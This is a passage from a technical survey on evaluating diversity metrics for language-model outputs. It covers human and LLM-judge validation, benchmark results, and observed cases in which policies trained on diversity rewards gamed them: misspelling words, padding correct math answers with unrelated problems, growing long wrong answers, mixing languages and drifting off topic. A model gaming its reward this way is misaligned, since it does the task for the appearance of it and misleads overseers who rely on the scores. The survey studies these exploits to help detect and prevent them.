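| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

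The correlations in the two halves of the table are on different scales because the parameter in the content test has only two values. Even a metric that separated the two kinds of set perfectly would reach a correlation of just 0.87 in that test, so the human ratings of story endings, at 0.85, are close to the maximum. With the best possible cut-off, they classify 95% of the story sets correctly, compared with 90% for Sentence-BERT and 77% for distinct-n. For replies, human ratings classify 81% correctly and Sentence-BERT 79%, a difference of only about four sets in 200.

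### Why the two tests reverse the ranking

Distinct-n ranks first of the four scores in the temperature test and last in the content test. The answers about Saturday show how this can happen. Raising the temperature changes a set like R, with exact repeats, into one more like N, with odd words, and distinct-1 rises from 0.33 to 0.47, as the temperature test requires. The content test compares sets like P with sets like C, and distinct-1 ranks these in the wrong order, with 1.00 for P and 0.58 for C.

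Real writers don't produce such an extreme contrast. Tevet and Berant encouraged them to vary their wording in both kinds of set, so distinct-n was close to its maximum for both, which left little room for a difference between their scores. It still distinguished them to some extent, because new content usually brings new words.

Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes form. If so, the human correlations in the temperature test were lower because raters gave little credit for superficial changes, not because they judged badly. The raters might also have marked down garbled responses for poor quality, which would lower the correlation too. The test can't separate these explanations.

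The ranking in the temperature test also depends on the type of correlation. For replies, a metric that compares n-gram counts had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, ahead of the human ratings at 0.81. With Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, the human ratings were ahead, 0.77 to 0.60. The n-gram score is already high at low temperatures and has little room to rise, so it orders the sets well but exaggerates the early differences. That is enough for ranking models, but a training reward also depends on the size of the differences.

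This kind of test can also fail if the parameter it varies doesn't consistently change diversity. Tevet and Berant repeated the experiment with top-k sampling, in which the model chooses only among the $k$ most likely tokens. For story endings, every automatic metric's correlation with $k$ was between 0.16 and 0.23. The same metrics had correlated well with temperature, so changing $k$ probably has little consistent effect on the diversity of these endings.

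### Taking away the help from wording

In the content test, a metric can get part of its score from wording alone, because sets with more varied content also tend to have more varied words. To remove this advantage, Tevet and Berant collected McDiv, a larger benchmark of about 6,000 sets, and selected about half of them for a harder subset, McDiv nuggets.

They sorted the sets by distinct-n and divided them into groups of 40 with similar scores. From each group they drew equal numbers of sets with high and low content diversity. If a group contained 35 high sets and 5 low ones, for example, they could keep at most 5 of each. This sampling brings the correlation between distinct-n and content diversity in the resulting subset to about zero, so the correlation is not a finding about distinct-n.

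The other metrics' results are more informative, because they show how much each had relied on differences in wording:

| Metric | McDiv: stories | Nuggets: stories | McDiv: replies | Nuggets: replies | McDiv: film lines | Nuggets: film lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTScore | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

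BERTScore loses around 40% of its correlation on each task. Sentence-BERT loses much less, so more of its success comes from something other than word overlap. On 200 sets per task from the subset, human ratings reached 0.78, 0.70 and 0.84, about 0.1 higher on each task than Sentence-BERT's 0.68, 0.60 and 0.75.

Even these human figures don't measure how well people perceive diversity in general. The labels record what the writers were told to do, and a writer may have failed to find five different things to say. If a rater gives such a set a low score, the test counts that score as an error.

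### How to ask people

Human ratings are only as good as the procedure for collecting them. Tevet and Berant compared several procedures and tried out others in a pilot with graduate students in language processing. Their results support the following advice:

- **Have people rate the whole set.** Rating the similarity of every pair and averaging the results gave a correlation with temperature of 0.74 for replies, compared with 0.81 for ratings of the whole set. It also cost \$1,120 per experiment instead of \$360, even with only five responses per set.
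- **Ask about quality first.** As the first section explained, this is meant to stop raters from giving varied but poor sets a low score for diversity.
- **Make sure raters have read the prompt.** The workers had to write a response of their own before they rated the set.
- **Show at most ten responses.** The students found larger sets difficult to judge.
- **Collect enough ratings.** Results became stable at about 200 sets with ten ratings each.

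Asking about form and content separately didn't help much. In the content test, asking about content gave correlations of 0.84, 0.67 and 0.75, close to those from asking about diversity in general. Ratings of form should have been similar for sets with high and low content diversity, since the writers varied their wording in both. But for replies, the form ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with content diversity. Raters may have let differences in content affect their ratings of form, or the writers may not have varied form equally in both kinds of set. Researchers who ask only about form therefore can't assume that the ratings exclude content.

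When people judged which of two sets was more diverse, their answers had correlations of 0.87 to 0.89 with the difference in temperature. But the automatic metrics also did better in that version of the test, so the result didn't show that ranking is a better way to question people.

### Using a language model as the annotator

Later researchers have used language models to avoid the cost of human ratings. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compared 12 metrics on a task that asks for plausible sentences containing given words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple". It checked the metrics against GPT-4o's ratings of sets of four sentences, on a scale from 1 to 5.

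Three other language models wrote the sentences. The good sets contained ordinary sentences, sometimes with one or more replaced by paraphrases. The researchers made bad sets by asking for grammatical nonsense or by shuffling the nouns or all the words in ordinary sentences. They then counted how often each metric agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets was more diverse. Both sets in a pair were always of the same kind, good or bad, and the researchers left out pairs whose ratings differed by less than half a point.

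When the researchers asked the annotator, GPT-4o, to choose the more diverse of two sets, it chose the second 87% of the time, even though they had randomized the order. To correct this, they had it rate each set separately, averaged the ratings over five runs, and added human-rated examples to the instructions.

The table gives results for sentences by GPT-4-turbo. The last three columns show each metric's average score, where higher means more diverse.

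| Metric | Agreement with GPT-4o: good sets | Agreement with GPT-4o: bad sets | Ordinary sentences | Grammatical nonsense | All words shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 − self-BLEU (length 3) | 73.5% | 27.6% | 79.5 | 81.0 | 96.8 |
| Distinct-4 | 61.7% | 65.9% | 93.0 | 90.3 | 99.9 |
| Mean cosine distance | 72.3% | 80.7% | 26.8 | 42.0 | 27.6 |
| Chamfer Distance | 80.2% | 80.8% | 20.1 | 35.2 | 21.3 |
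| Vendi score (order 0.5, embeddings) | 80.2% | 81.1% | 2.67 | 2.59 | 2.72 |

Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o 27.6% of the time on bad sets, compared with 50% for guessing, so it usually ranked them in the opposite order. Shuffling breaks up almost every run of three words, which registers as a large gain in diversity under self-BLEU. The embedding metrics agreed with GPT-4o about as often on bad sets as on good ones, so Zhang and colleagues recommend them.

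That recommendation needs a qualification, because all five metrics gave shuffled sentences a higher average score than ordinary sentences containing the same words. Mean cosine distance and Chamfer Distance scored grammatical nonsense much higher still. The agreement figures don't reflect this problem because the researchers never compared a good set with a bad one. Developers need that comparison most, since a policy can move from good text to bad during training. Zhang and colleagues themselves advise against evaluating diversity without quality.

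Embeddings also have a smaller advantage on good text than the overall results suggest. On good sets written by GPT-4-turbo, mean cosine distance did no better than self-BLEU. In a second dataset, where models explain why a statement makes no sense, the Vendi score agreed with GPT-4o on 77.4% of pairs and self-BLEU on 77.3%. In a third, which asks for different ways to relate two concepts, the Vendi score agreed on 67.2% and self-BLEU on 59.7%.

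Five trained annotators checked GPT-4o's judgments on 70 pairs of good sets and agreed with them 80.6% of the time on average. The annotators agreed moderately with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). They did not check GPT-4o's judgments on bad sets, so those results depend entirely on GPT-4o.

Even for good sets, if a metric and a person each agree with GPT-4o on about 80% of the same pairs, they could agree with each other on anywhere from about 60% to 100% of them. The rate would be 100% if they disagreed with GPT-4o on the same pairs, about 60% if they disagreed with it on entirely different pairs, and about 68% if their errors were independent. Checking a metric against a language model therefore leaves considerable uncertainty about how well the metric matches human judgments, even when the model itself has passed a check against them.

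### A metric based on surprise

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) uses Tevet and Berant's benchmark to test a metric that needs neither an encoder nor a judge. The metric measures how well a language model can predict a response given the other responses in the set. For instance, after two copies of "I will go swimming", a third copy would be easy to predict. The third plan in set C should be harder to predict.

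The metric is $C \times a_n$. The surprise $a_n$ is the number of bits per byte the model needs to encode the last response given all the others, averaged over random orders. Random characters would also be surprising, so the metric multiplies $a_n$ by a plausibility factor $C = 2^{-h}$, where $h$ is the average bits per byte when the model encodes each response alone.

This metric classified fewer sets correctly than Sentence-BERT in all nine comparisons across the original content test, McDiv and McDiv nuggets. The gap ranged from 3.0 to 16.9 percentage points. Its best result was 84.6% on McDiv's film lines, where Sentence-BERT scored 89.7%. On McDiv's stories and replies, even distinct-n was slightly more accurate than the new metric.

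These figures may somewhat overstate the metric's performance, since Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing how it performed on the whole benchmark. They also found a flaw in McDiv nuggets, whose paraphrased sets tend to repeat specific, dramatic endings. A language model assigns these endings lower probability than typical ones, so a metric based on surprise can score the sets too high even if it correctly detects the repetition. The plausibility factor partly corrects for this, so its benefit on the benchmark may not carry over to other text.

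On the temperature test, surprise alone had correlations of 0.78 for stories, 0.92 for replies and 0.93 for film lines, slightly higher than those of distinct-n. Khoriaty and colleagues don't count this as evidence of meaningful diversity, because raising the temperature directly increases the randomness that $a_n$ measures.

### A geometric measure

Ba and colleagues tested PLDiv, their measure derived from merging clusters, more narrowly. They used Tevet and Berant's temperature data, which has 1,000 response sets per task, and the human ratings of 200 of those sets. With each of five encoders, they examined how well PLDiv and three other measures predicted the temperature and the ratings.

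PLDiv was the best predictor of temperature on every task with every encoder. It was also the best predictor of human ratings on replies with all five encoders, and on all three tasks with the two newest encoders. With the other three, it predicted ratings of stories and film lines about as well as the Vendi score did.

Ba and colleagues take these results as evidence that PLDiv captures semantic diversity. The temperature results give little support for that claim if temperature mainly changes wording. The human ratings are better evidence, but the raters judged sets that also differed in temperature, so a measure could match their ratings fairly well by detecting exact repeats at low temperature and garbled sentences at high temperature. Ba and colleagues didn't use the content test, so their study doesn't show whether PLDiv can distinguish sets like P from sets like C.

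### When a judge and people prefer the same model

The tests above apply a metric to many sets whose diversity varies in a known way. Papers that propose training methods usually report a much smaller check on their own models. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, for example, calls its GPT-4o-mini judge consistent with human assessments, based on the 18-prompt study described in the previous section.

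The judge and the people both preferred DQO's responses overall, but this is only limited support for using the judge in place of people's ratings. A more demanding test is whether the judge's preference was strongest on the same prompts as people's. Suppose both gave DQO between 0.7 and 0.9 on each of the 18 prompts, where 1 is the strongest preference for DQO. They would agree on the better model every time, yet their ratings could have any correlation, even a negative one.

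Eighteen prompts are also too few to estimate this correlation well. If the ratings are roughly normal, the correlation would have to reach about 0.47 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. A correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.73, and one of 0.8 would have an interval from 0.53 to 0.92. A moderate correlation in a study this small would therefore be compatible with either a fairly good judge or a useless one.

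### When people disagree with the metric

The human study of DivLM, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's story-writing method, illustrates the opposite problem. It compared DivLM with DQO and with Diversified Direct Preference Optimization (DDPO), which gives more weight in preference training to responses whose embeddings are far from the others. For each of 30 prompts, three people rated a set of five stories from each model for quality and diversity, each from 1 to 5. The automatic scores come from a separate test with 100 prompts and ten stories per set.

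| Measure | DQO | DDPO | DivLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human quality rating | 4.006 | 1.794 | 4.017 |
| Human diversity rating | 2.823 | 2.950 | 3.872 |
| Automatic diversity reward | 0.380 | 0.638 | 0.705 |
| Embedding distance | 0.135 | 0.236 | 0.226 |
| Share of complete stories | 98.3% | 1.7% | 98.5% |

The human ratings and the automatic reward rank the three models in the same order for diversity, but they differ on where DDPO falls between the other two. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos report that DivLM's lead over DDPO was 31.25% in the human ratings and 10.50% in the automatic scores. These percentages are hard to compare because one scale starts at 1 and the other at 0. The difference is clearer when measured as a share of the distance from DQO to DivLM. DDPO is 79% of the way to DivLM on the automatic reward, but only 12% of the way in the human ratings. On embedding distance,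 it is slightly beyond DivLM.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that raters may have given DDPO low diversity ratings because its stories were bad. The students in Tevet and Berant's pilot marked down the diversity of bad text in this way, and DDPO's quality rating of 1.794 is low enough to make the same bias plausible. If this explanation is right, the human ratings understate how diverse DDPO's stories were.

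But DDPO's automatic reward may also have been too high. Almost none of its stories were complete, and about 60% contained comments that didn't belong to the story. A judge can still assign such a fragment a genre and a tone and list its names, so five fragments with different labels and characters would get a high score even if none of them developed a plot. A reader who found little difference between them wouldn't necessarily be biased, just as a rater would be right to ignore the nonsense words in set N and give it a low score for diversity.

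We can't tell from the published averages how much each explanation contributes. A follow-up experiment could cut off complete stories from DivLM before the end and ask new raters how diverse the shortened sets are. If the genres, tones and main characters stayed the same, any drop in ratings would show how much raters' scores depend on the stories being finished. The raters could then list the differences they noticed. If they listed as many as before but still gave lower ratings, this would suggest that story quality biases the ratings. If they listed fewer, the missing endings had probably removed some real variety.

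DDPO is a poor choice for writing stories under either explanation. Which explanation is correct matters more when training a model with the automatic reward, because the policy could learn to produce fragments if the metric gives them too much credit. DivLM guards against this by withholding the diversity reward from stories that fail a minimum quality check.

### From ordinary text to optimized text

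Most tests in this section use text that people wrote, or that models produced without a reward for diversity. A metric can do well on such text by relying on patterns that the writers had no reason to break. The workers in the content test usually changed their words when they changed their message, so distinct-n could detect some differences in content. But a policy rewarded for distinct-n can raise its score by changing its words without changing its message.

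High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't limit how often a metric will fail during training. Suppose a metric ranks 198 of 200 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 99%, and gets the other two wrong because they contain stray nonsense words. If such words raise a policy's reward during training, the policy may learn to add them to every response. An error that was rare on the benchmark would then affect all of the policy's output, even though the metric's benchmark accuracy would still be 99%.

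Optimization also involves far more text than a validation study covers. DivLM's policy writes ten stories for each of its 3,000 training prompts, or 30,000 stories in one pass. People had checked the judge's labels on 100 stories. An error that affects one story in a thousand would probably not appear in that check, but it would occur about 30 times in each pass. Each time the error raised the reward, training would make similar stories more likely.

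Some of these errors are easy to find even without optimization, such as the one shown by the shuffled sentences in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Khoriaty and colleagues found another when they tested their metric on artificial response sets. With the same language model they had used for the benchmark, a set of scrambled responses scored 0.29, while a coherent set with three distinct kinds of answer scored 0.19. The plausibility factor kept the score for pure noise down to 0.05, but it did not prevent the scrambled set from outscoring the coherent one.

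The DivLM study avoids part of this problem because people rated the output of trained policies. They gave the highest diversity ratings to the policy trained on the automatic reward, which is evidence that its gain in diversity was real. The same reward was much less reliable for DDPO, whose training had led to very different text. A developer who uses a metric as a reward therefore needs new human ratings of the trained policy's responses. These ratings should include the sets of responses whose scores rose most, since any metric errors the policy has learned to exploit are most likely to appear there.

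## Scores raised by noise, padding and topic drift

Nonsense words raise most diversity scores, and we can calculate by how much. Take set R, in which all three responses are "I will go swimming", and add $m$ nonsense words to each response, never using the same one twice. The set now has $12+3m$ words, of which $4+3m$ are different. In each response, 4 of the $4+m$ words and 3 of the $3+m$ bigrams still match the other responses. With n-grams up to length 2, this gives

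$$\text{distinct-1} = \frac{4+3m}{12+3m}, \qquad \text{self-BLEU} = \sqrt{\frac{4}{4+m}\cdot\frac{3}{3+m}}$$

| Set | Different plans | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU (low means diverse) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| R with 1 nonsense word per response (set N) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| R with 3 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| R with 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
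| C (different content) | 3 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Adding three nonsense words to each response is enough to beat set C on distinct-1 and self-BLEU and match it on distinct-2, although the padded set still contains only one plan.

Training can gradually teach a policy to add noise. Suppose it samples "I will go swimming" twice and "I will go swimming florp" once, and each response's reward is 1 minus its BLEU against the other two. The plain responses score 0 and the one with "florp" scores 0.23, so the update makes that response more likely. If all the responses later end in "florp", they match again and the word no longer earns a reward. Training therefore favours adding unpredictable words in general over adding any particular word.

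Random text scores even better on compression metrics. If all 26 letters are equally likely, each one carries $\log_2 26 = 4.7$ bits of information. A plain text file uses 8 bits per letter, so the compression ratio can't get much above $8/4.7 = 1.7$. Gzip saves almost no space by replacing repeated strings with pointers, because random letters repeat only in very short strings, and a pointer takes about as much space as the letters themselves. The news articles that Shaib and colleagues measured had a ratio of about 2.5, so random letters would score as far more diverse.

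Embedding metrics give higher diversity scores to responses that drift off topic. An encoder's training pushes the embeddings of unrelated sentences apart, so two texts on different subjects tend to have a cosine similarity near 0 and a distance near 1. The average distance between a finished Olmo 3 model's responses to the same prompt is far lower, at about 0.12.

A response doesn't have to abandon its answer to benefit from this. Suppose an encoder averages the vectors of a response's tokens, and several identical answers each continue with a different unrelated text. If the added text makes up a share $p$ of each response, the cosine between two responses is roughly

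$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{(1-p)^2+p^2}$$

When the added text is as long as the answer, the cosine falls from 1 to 0.5, the value we assumed earlier for the three different plans in set C. When it is three times as long, the cosine falls to 0.1. These figures are approximate because real encoders compute each token's vector from the surrounding text, but they show why padding raises diversity scores so much.

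### Misspellings in an early dialogue model

An early case of such gaming comes from Niu and Bansal (2020), in *AVGOUT*, who trained chatbots on technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. They wanted to discourage dull replies without writing a list of dull words by hand. During training, they kept a running average of the probability that the model gave to each token in its vocabulary. In one version, they used these averages to reward the replies that the model sampled. If the tokens in a reply have average probabilities $P_1,\dots,P_N$, the reward is

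$$B = 1 - \frac{P_1+\dots+P_N}{\text{number of different tokens in the reply}}$$

For four different tokens with average probabilities of 0.05, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, the reward is 0.91. Repeating the second token would lower it to 0.86, because the sum of the probabilities grows while the number of different tokens stays at four.

Any reply made up entirely of rare tokens, even just one, scores close to the maximum of 1, whether or not it means anything. The penalty for repetition doesn't prevent this, because it depends on how common the repeated token is. A token with an average probability of 0.00001 scores 0.9999 even if the reply repeats it ten times. The reward also scores each reply separately, so it doesn't measure whether replies differ from each other.

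Niu and Bansal found that their model sometimes "cheats" by misspelling words, since a misspelled word is a rarer token than the correct one. They don't report how often this happened or which of their four trained versions did it.

Two features of the training limited the damage. The running average changes as the model does, so a rare token that the model starts to overuse gradually loses its value. This is slow because each batch contributes only 1% to the average, which takes about 69 batches to move halfway to a new level. Niu and Bansal also kept training the model to predict the human replies in their data, which pulled it back toward ordinary language and probably helped more than the changing average. But people also make typing errors in chat, so this training did the least to prevent misspellings, the error that the model learned.

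People also rated the replies, because the metric alone couldn't distinguish a better model from one that exploited it. The model trained with the reward scored 3.61 for plausibility and 2.88 for richness of content, compared with 3.46 and 2.62 for the same model without it. The reward had evidently not turned the replies into strings of rare tokens. The gain in richness was modest, though, and two older systems in the comparison scored higher.

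### A second problem after the answer

The clearest documented case of padding is in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, which introduced DQO. The researchers trained a small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. At first, the quality reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The diversity reward came from DQO's determinant.

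In one problem, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than her number of silver coins, and the task is to find how many coins she has altogether. The policy correctly calculated $70 + (70 - 30) = 110$. It then wrote an unrelated multiple-choice problem about the last digit of $5^1 + 5^2 + \dots + 5^{2005}$ and began to solve it.

The extra text did not lower the quality reward, which depended only on the answer, and the answer was already correct. It raised the diversity reward because the encoder embedded the whole response, so identical solutions with different problems attached would have quite different embeddings.

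The way GRPO computes advantages can strengthen this incentive. If all four responses in a group are correct, their equal quality rewards cancel and only the diversity reward is left. Suppose one response contains padding and has a slightly higher diversity reward than the other three, which are identical. After division by the standard deviation, the padded response has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58, however small the difference in reward, so halving the weight on diversity would not change these numbers.

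The KL penalty probably offered little protection. A model trained on mathematical documents has likely seen many pages where one problem follows another, so a new problem after a solution is much more probable than a random string.

The researchers then tried to reward only on-topic responses by multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response. An unrelated problem lowers that similarity, so it should now reduce the reward.

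The policy adapted by adding text that resembled the prompt. In another problem, it had to calculate the total hours Bobby spends on lunches and breaks over five days. It correctly answered 5, then added a new problem about how long Bobby has to walk his dog, who is on a diet. It also repeated the prompt's instruction to think step by step and mark the final answer, which would have made the response even more similar to the prompt. The new problem is confusing, and the policy's solution ignores one of its conditions.

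A calculation with invented cosines shows how the change could have had this effect. Suppose three of the four responses are the same correct answer, and the fourth is that answer plus another problem of equal length. The plain answer has a cosine of 0.8 with the prompt. If the added problem is unrelated, its cosine is 0 with both the prompt and the answer. If it is about the same character, its cosine is 0.6 with the prompt and 0.5 with the answer. The table shows how much more diversity reward DQO's formula gives the padded response than a plain one.

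| Added text | Gain from padding, original reward | Gain after multiplying by similarity to the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated problem | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| New problem about the same character | 0.12 | 0.10 |

With these numbers, padding still raises the score after the change, but adding a problem about the same character now raises it more than adding an unrelated one. Similarity to the prompt measures whether a response as a whole is on topic. It can't distinguish text that helps answer the question from extra text on the same topic.

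The padding stopped when the researchers replaced the check on the final answer with a reward model that scored the quality of the entire response. An unnecessary problem could now lower the quality reward by more than it added to the diversity reward. With the reward model, the chance that at least one of ten responses was correct was 91.2% for DQO, compared with 87.9% for training on quality alone. The accuracy of a single response was about the same, at 76.3% for DQO and 76.8% for training on quality alone.

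The paper illustrates each kind of padding with one response and doesn't report how common either was. It shows that both exploits occurred, but not how quickly they spread or whether every training run would produce them. The reward model's success was also shown only in these runs, which lasted three passes through the data. Longer training might produce padding that the reward model doesn't penalize. The researchers consider the need for a reward model a limitation, because many reasoning tasks use only a check on the final answer.

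### Longer and longer wrong answers

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* reports another observed case, with metrics based on text overlap. Its method, DIVER, trains models on harder mathematics problems using groups of eight responses. One version of the diversity reward is 1 minus the average BLEU between a response and each of the others in its group. Another is the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response.

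The second reward follows the same arithmetic as distinct-1. A response with four formulas, all of which also occur in other responses, scores 0. Adding four formulas that no other response contains raises the score to 4/8, or 0.5, and adding 36 instead raises it to 0.9, whether or not the formulas help solve the problem.

The researchers compared four ways of giving the reward:

| Responses that get the diversity reward | Result |
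| --- | --- |
| Correct ones only | Best accuracy, no runaway growth in length |
| All | Length grew sharply and accuracy fell |
| Wrong ones only | Length grew sharply and accuracy fell |
| All, with a penalty for length | Length stayed under control, but accuracy was still poor |

They attribute the growth to the policy exploiting long responses to get larger bonuses. The last row suggests that length was not the only problem. Even with the penalty in place, a wrong answer could still earn more reward for being unusual. When all eight answers to a problem are wrong, they all get zero reward for correctness, so diversity alone determines which wrong answers become more likely.

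Restricting the diversity reward to correct responses worked in DIVER, but this alone could not have prevented the padding on GSM8K, where the policy added extra text after correct answers. DIVER also capped the diversity reward and reduced its weight during training, so the comparison doesn't show that the restriction is enough.

The case also raises doubts about the paper's theoretical guarantee that DIVER's diversity reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The guarantee relies on potential-based reward shaping, a technique that Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. This technique gives each state a number, called its potential, and rewards each step by the change in potential. Because DIVER uses diversity as the potential, the changes add up to the diversity of the finished response, and the total reward is correctness plus a diversity bonus.

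That bonus can change which response is best. If two responses are both correct but one contains padding that makes it more diverse, they get the same reward without the bonus, but the padded one gets a higher reward with it. The usual guarantee for potential-based shaping requires the potential to be zero at the end, so that the bonuses cancel over the whole response. DIVER's potential ends at the diversity score instead, so the guarantee doesn't protect against padding. The researchers acknowledge that a policy may still exploit the bonus, which is why they added the other safeguards.

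### Weakening the restraints

Removing or weakening part of a training method shows how much that part was restraining the rest. In the DQO ablation described earlier, for example, a smaller multiplier on the identity matrix gave diversity more weight. The table adds results for other settings and for GSM8K. Its last column gives pass@10, which for Dolly is the average quality of the best of ten responses and for GSM8K is the chance that at least one of ten is correct.

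| Task | Diversity weight $\alpha$ | Multiplier on $I$ | Distinct-1 | One response | Pass@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolly | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 6.56 | 8.74 |
| Dolly | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 6.72 | 8.90 |
| Dolly | 1 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 3.44 | 6.38 |
| Dolly | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 6.04 | 8.75 |
| GSM8K | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| GSM8K | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 73.3% | 93.9% |
| GSM8K | 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 76.7% | 92.7% |
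| GSM8K | 2 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 63.5% | 91.3% |

On Dolly with $\alpha = 1$, the smallest multiplier made the responses so much worse that the best of ten (6.38) scored below an average single response at the default setting (6.56). The added variety was of no use even to someone who reads ten responses and keeps the best. A reward model scored whole responses in these runs too, so it can prevent gaming only if the drop in quality lowers the policy's reward by more than the added diversity raises it.

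The change was less damaging on GSM8K. With $\alpha = 1$, single responses became slightly less accurate, but the chance that at least one of ten was correct (pass@10) rose from 91.2% to 93.9%, so at least some of the new variety was useful. With $\alpha = 2$, accuracy fell by 13 percentage points and pass@10 also fell.

Small differences in the Dolly results mean little, because the paper gives a quality of 5.92 elsewhere for what appears to be the same default setting. The drop in quality from 6.56 to 3.44 as the diversity score rose is much larger than that discrepancy. But the paper includes no responses from these runs, so we can't tell whether the policy produced random words, drifted off topic or gave poor answers of some other kind.

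*Forty Shades of Blue* describes similar experiments with MoDA, a method that tells the model in the prompt that it is "role 1", "role 2" and so on, and rewards each role's response for its embedding distance from the nearest other response. The policy trained on this diversity reward alone got the best diversity scores of all the versions compared. But its accuracy on general tests was the lowest when it answered without a role, and collapsed completely when it answered with one.

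The researchers also found that without a penalty for using the wrong language, quality sometimes dropped because the policy exploited the metric by mixing languages. Switching language changes the wording while keeping the meaning. "I will go swimming" and "Voy a nadar" share no words, so distinct-n and self-BLEU give the pair a perfect diversity score. MoDA uses the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2. An encoder whose training data contains few translations may also place these two sentences far apart.

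### Leaving the subject

An optimizer has more to gain from topic drift than from padding when nothing checks whether a response answers the prompt. Suppose two responses are both "I will go swimming" and we can choose the third. Adding "I will stay home", whose embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the others, gives a mean pairwise distance of 0.33. Adding a fact about volcanoes, with a cosine similarity of 0, gives 0.67, so ignoring the question scores twice as high as answering it differently.

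Drift can also be partial: a response may stay on the general subject but drop one of the prompt's conditions. In one example from *Forty Shades of Blue*, the prompt asked for one well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The untrained model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in all six samples. After training, the six roles named *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Great Gatsby*.

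The six books are all different, which is a real gain in variety, but *To Kill a Mockingbird* and *The Great Gatsby* meet the condition much more clearly than *The Night Fire*, a recent crime novel. Finding a different book is easier than finding one that also appears often in such lists, and an embedding distance scores both the same. The repeated "Night" in the titles also suggests that the policy wasn't choosing freely among well-regarded books.

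The same method produced very large distances when the model reasoned before answering. The table compares the trained model with the original Qwen3-8B in this setting. It shows the average distance between responses to the same prompt and each benchmark's own quality score.

| Benchmark | Distance: original | Distance: trained | Quality: original | Quality: trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
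| Infinite-Chat (open-ended requests) | 0.136 | 0.909 | not measured | not measured |
| *NoveltyBench* | 0.258 | 0.800 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| HypoBench (scientific hypotheses) | 0.164 | 0.875 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
| PreScience (ideas for new papers) | 0.136 | 0.194 | 3.79 | 3.68 |

A distance of 0.909 means an average cosine of about 0.09, which is close to what we would expect for unrelated texts. Responses to a very open request might legitimately differ that much, or they might have drifted off the subject, and the score alone can't show which. The quality figure that the paper reports alongside the Infinite-Chat result is the model's accuracy on general tests, measured without a role, so it doesn't measure the quality of the varied responses.

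On *NoveltyBench*, quality fell by about 30% as distance tripled, so the outputs may have drifted off topic or degraded in some other way. Quality fell only slightly on HypoBench, so more of the gain in distance there may be real variety. Without the reasoning step, the trained model improved on both measures on *NoveltyBench*, with distance rising from 0.224 to 0.470 and quality from 4.58 to 5.47. The method can therefore add useful variety, but the largest distances most need checking against the text.

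Rewards for distance may also affect long exchanges between models. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), several language models respond to one another over many rounds. The researchers trained them with a reward for moving away from recent responses, an early point in the conversation, and what the other models were producing at the same time. Semantic diversity within a conversation rose substantially, but new vocabulary levelled off early. In conversations without this training, new vocabulary kept accumulating.

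The models may have moved to a few distant subjects and stayed there. Once a conversation is far from its starting point, it can keep the part of the reward for distance without exploring further. The researchers conclude that the reward changed where the conversations went and how far apart they were, but did not clearly sustain broad exploration. They don't describe this as gaming. The result is better evidence that distance is an incomplete measure of exploration than that the models learned to exploit it.

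### Risks that researchers expected but did not observe

Many papers on diversity rewards warn about gaming and build in safeguards from the start. Their warnings are plausible, but they are predictions rather than observed cases. *Forty Shades of Blue*, for instance, predicts that rewarding diversity alone will favour irrelevant, malformed or needlessly long responses. It includes penalties for excessive length and formatting errors, but the only exploit it reports from removing a penalty is language mixing.

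Solati Dehkordi and Lampos left lexical and embedding metrics out of DivLM's main reward because they considered these metrics vulnerable to reward hacking. They also gave a fixed penalty to stories that were too short or incoherent, to keep the policy from earning a reward with them.

Their results also show that diversity scores can rise as text gets worse. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on a collection of fiction and then restored part of its ability to follow instructions. Over this stage, the average embedding distance between its stories rose from 0.125 to 0.174, and the average of their four diversity scores rose from 0.378 to 0.570, but the share of complete stories fell from 72.6% to 11.1%. The diversity scores alone would have suggested a large improvement. This stage didn't reward diversity, so the increase in scores wasn't gaming. Later training recovered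 the completeness and raised both scores further.

Noise may also inflate diversity scores for images. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) adds a diversity reward to the training of image generators, using a shaping scheme like DIVER's. The researchers clip the reward because they expect noisy or low-quality images to get exaggerated diversity scores, since such images lie far from the ones the prompt calls for. Without clipping, the least useful images could score highest, as random letters can when diversity is measured by compression.

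## Scores raised by paraphrase and by errors of the judge

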